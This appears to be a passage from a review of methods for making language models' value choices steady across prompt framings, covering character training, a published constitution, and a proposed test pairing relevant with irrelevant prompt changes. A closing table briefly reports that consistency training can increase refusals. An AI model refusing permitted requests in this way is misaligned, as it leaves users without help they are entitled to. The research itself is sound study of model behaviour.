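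Character training tries to change what the assistant is like in general. Maiya and colleagues wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona, trained a model on responses that fitted them, and then trained it further on its own reflections and conversations with itself. The simulator account predicts that this will last better than a system prompt, because it changes which character the model predicts the assistant to be. It did last better when users asked the model to stop playing the persona. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model continued from there. A classifier recognised the persona with a score of 0.86 to 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for models trained without the reflections.

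These results are mostly about the models' manner. A sarcastic model and a loving one might refuse the same request in different tones. Maiya and colleagues didn't test whether their models made the same value choices under different frames. They report little loss of ability except in a deliberately malicious persona, but Qwen 2.5 7B's score on a truthfulness test fell from 55% to about 48% with two benign personas.

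Anthropic takes a related approach by training Claude with a constitution, which it published in January 2026. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and it sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Explanations might carry over to new situations better than rules, but the document alone isn't evidence that Claude's answers are steady.

### When should an answer change?

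A model that never changed its answer would be steady but of little use. If a user adds that a patient is allergic to a drug, the model should stop recommending that drug. It is harder to tell whether a reminder should change the answer, because a reminder adds no new information. It should do so only if the model had not already given that consideration its proper weight. One could test this by giving the model a full list of considerations on both sides. If its answer then resembles the one it gave after the reminder, the reminder probably corrected an oversight.

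To test whether an intervention leaves a model open to good reasons, one could pair relevant changes with irrelevant ones. Suppose the question is whether a town should build a clinic on part of its park. In one version, the prompt adds that the town's old clinic is closing next month, and in another, that it is not closing. The two versions share nearly all their words, so a model that only reacts to the word "clinic" will answer both alike. This borrows from *FramingQA*, where adding a negation reverses the right answer but the question still names the same option. An irrelevant pair could say that the local newspaper is, or is not, changing its logo. Others could swap the order of the options or paraphrase the question. Then

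relevant shift = P(build, old clinic closing) − P(build, old clinic not closing)

and the irrelevant shift is the average size of the difference within the other pairs.

Suppose a model has a relevant shift of 40 points and an irrelevant shift of 30, and an intervention reduces them to 20 and 15. The model has only become less responsive to everything, yet this would count as a success on an ordinary consistency test. A better intervention would leave the relevant shift at 40 and reduce the irrelevant one to 15.

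People who haven't seen the model's answers should decide in advance which changes are relevant and which way each should shift the answer. Cases where they disagree are best left out. The added sentence should appear before the question in half of the prompts and after the options in the other half, since Gupta and colleagues found that position has a large effect. The questions should also be ones the model is undecided on, because if it already gives the same answer nearly every time, both shifts can look like zero.

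| Intervention | What becomes steadier | Strength of evidence | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| More repeats or temperature zero | The answer to one exact prompt | Strong, but neither deals with framing | Makes a frame-dependent answer look reliable |
| Counterbalancing | The measurement | Strong for order and labels | A model that always picks one letter looks neutral |
| Many wordings | The measurement | Moderate, mostly from tests with right answers | The average depends on the wordings chosen |
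| Value anchoring | How well answers fit together in one session | Strong for that, weak for resisting frames | Replaces the model's usual values |
| System prompt that states values | The model, until later text outweighs it | Weak for value choices | The model may keep describing itself the same way while its behaviour fades |
| Considerations on both sides | The model | Suggestive, from work on stereotypes | Pulls answers towards the middle or towards "unknown" |
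| Clearing, shortening or summarising context | The model, against drift | Indirect | Can remove facts that matter |
| Consistency training | The model, for changes like those in training | Strong for those, weak for value questions | Weakens correct hints; can increase refusals |
| Character training | Mostly the model's manner | Moderate, from small models | Can reduce truthfulness |
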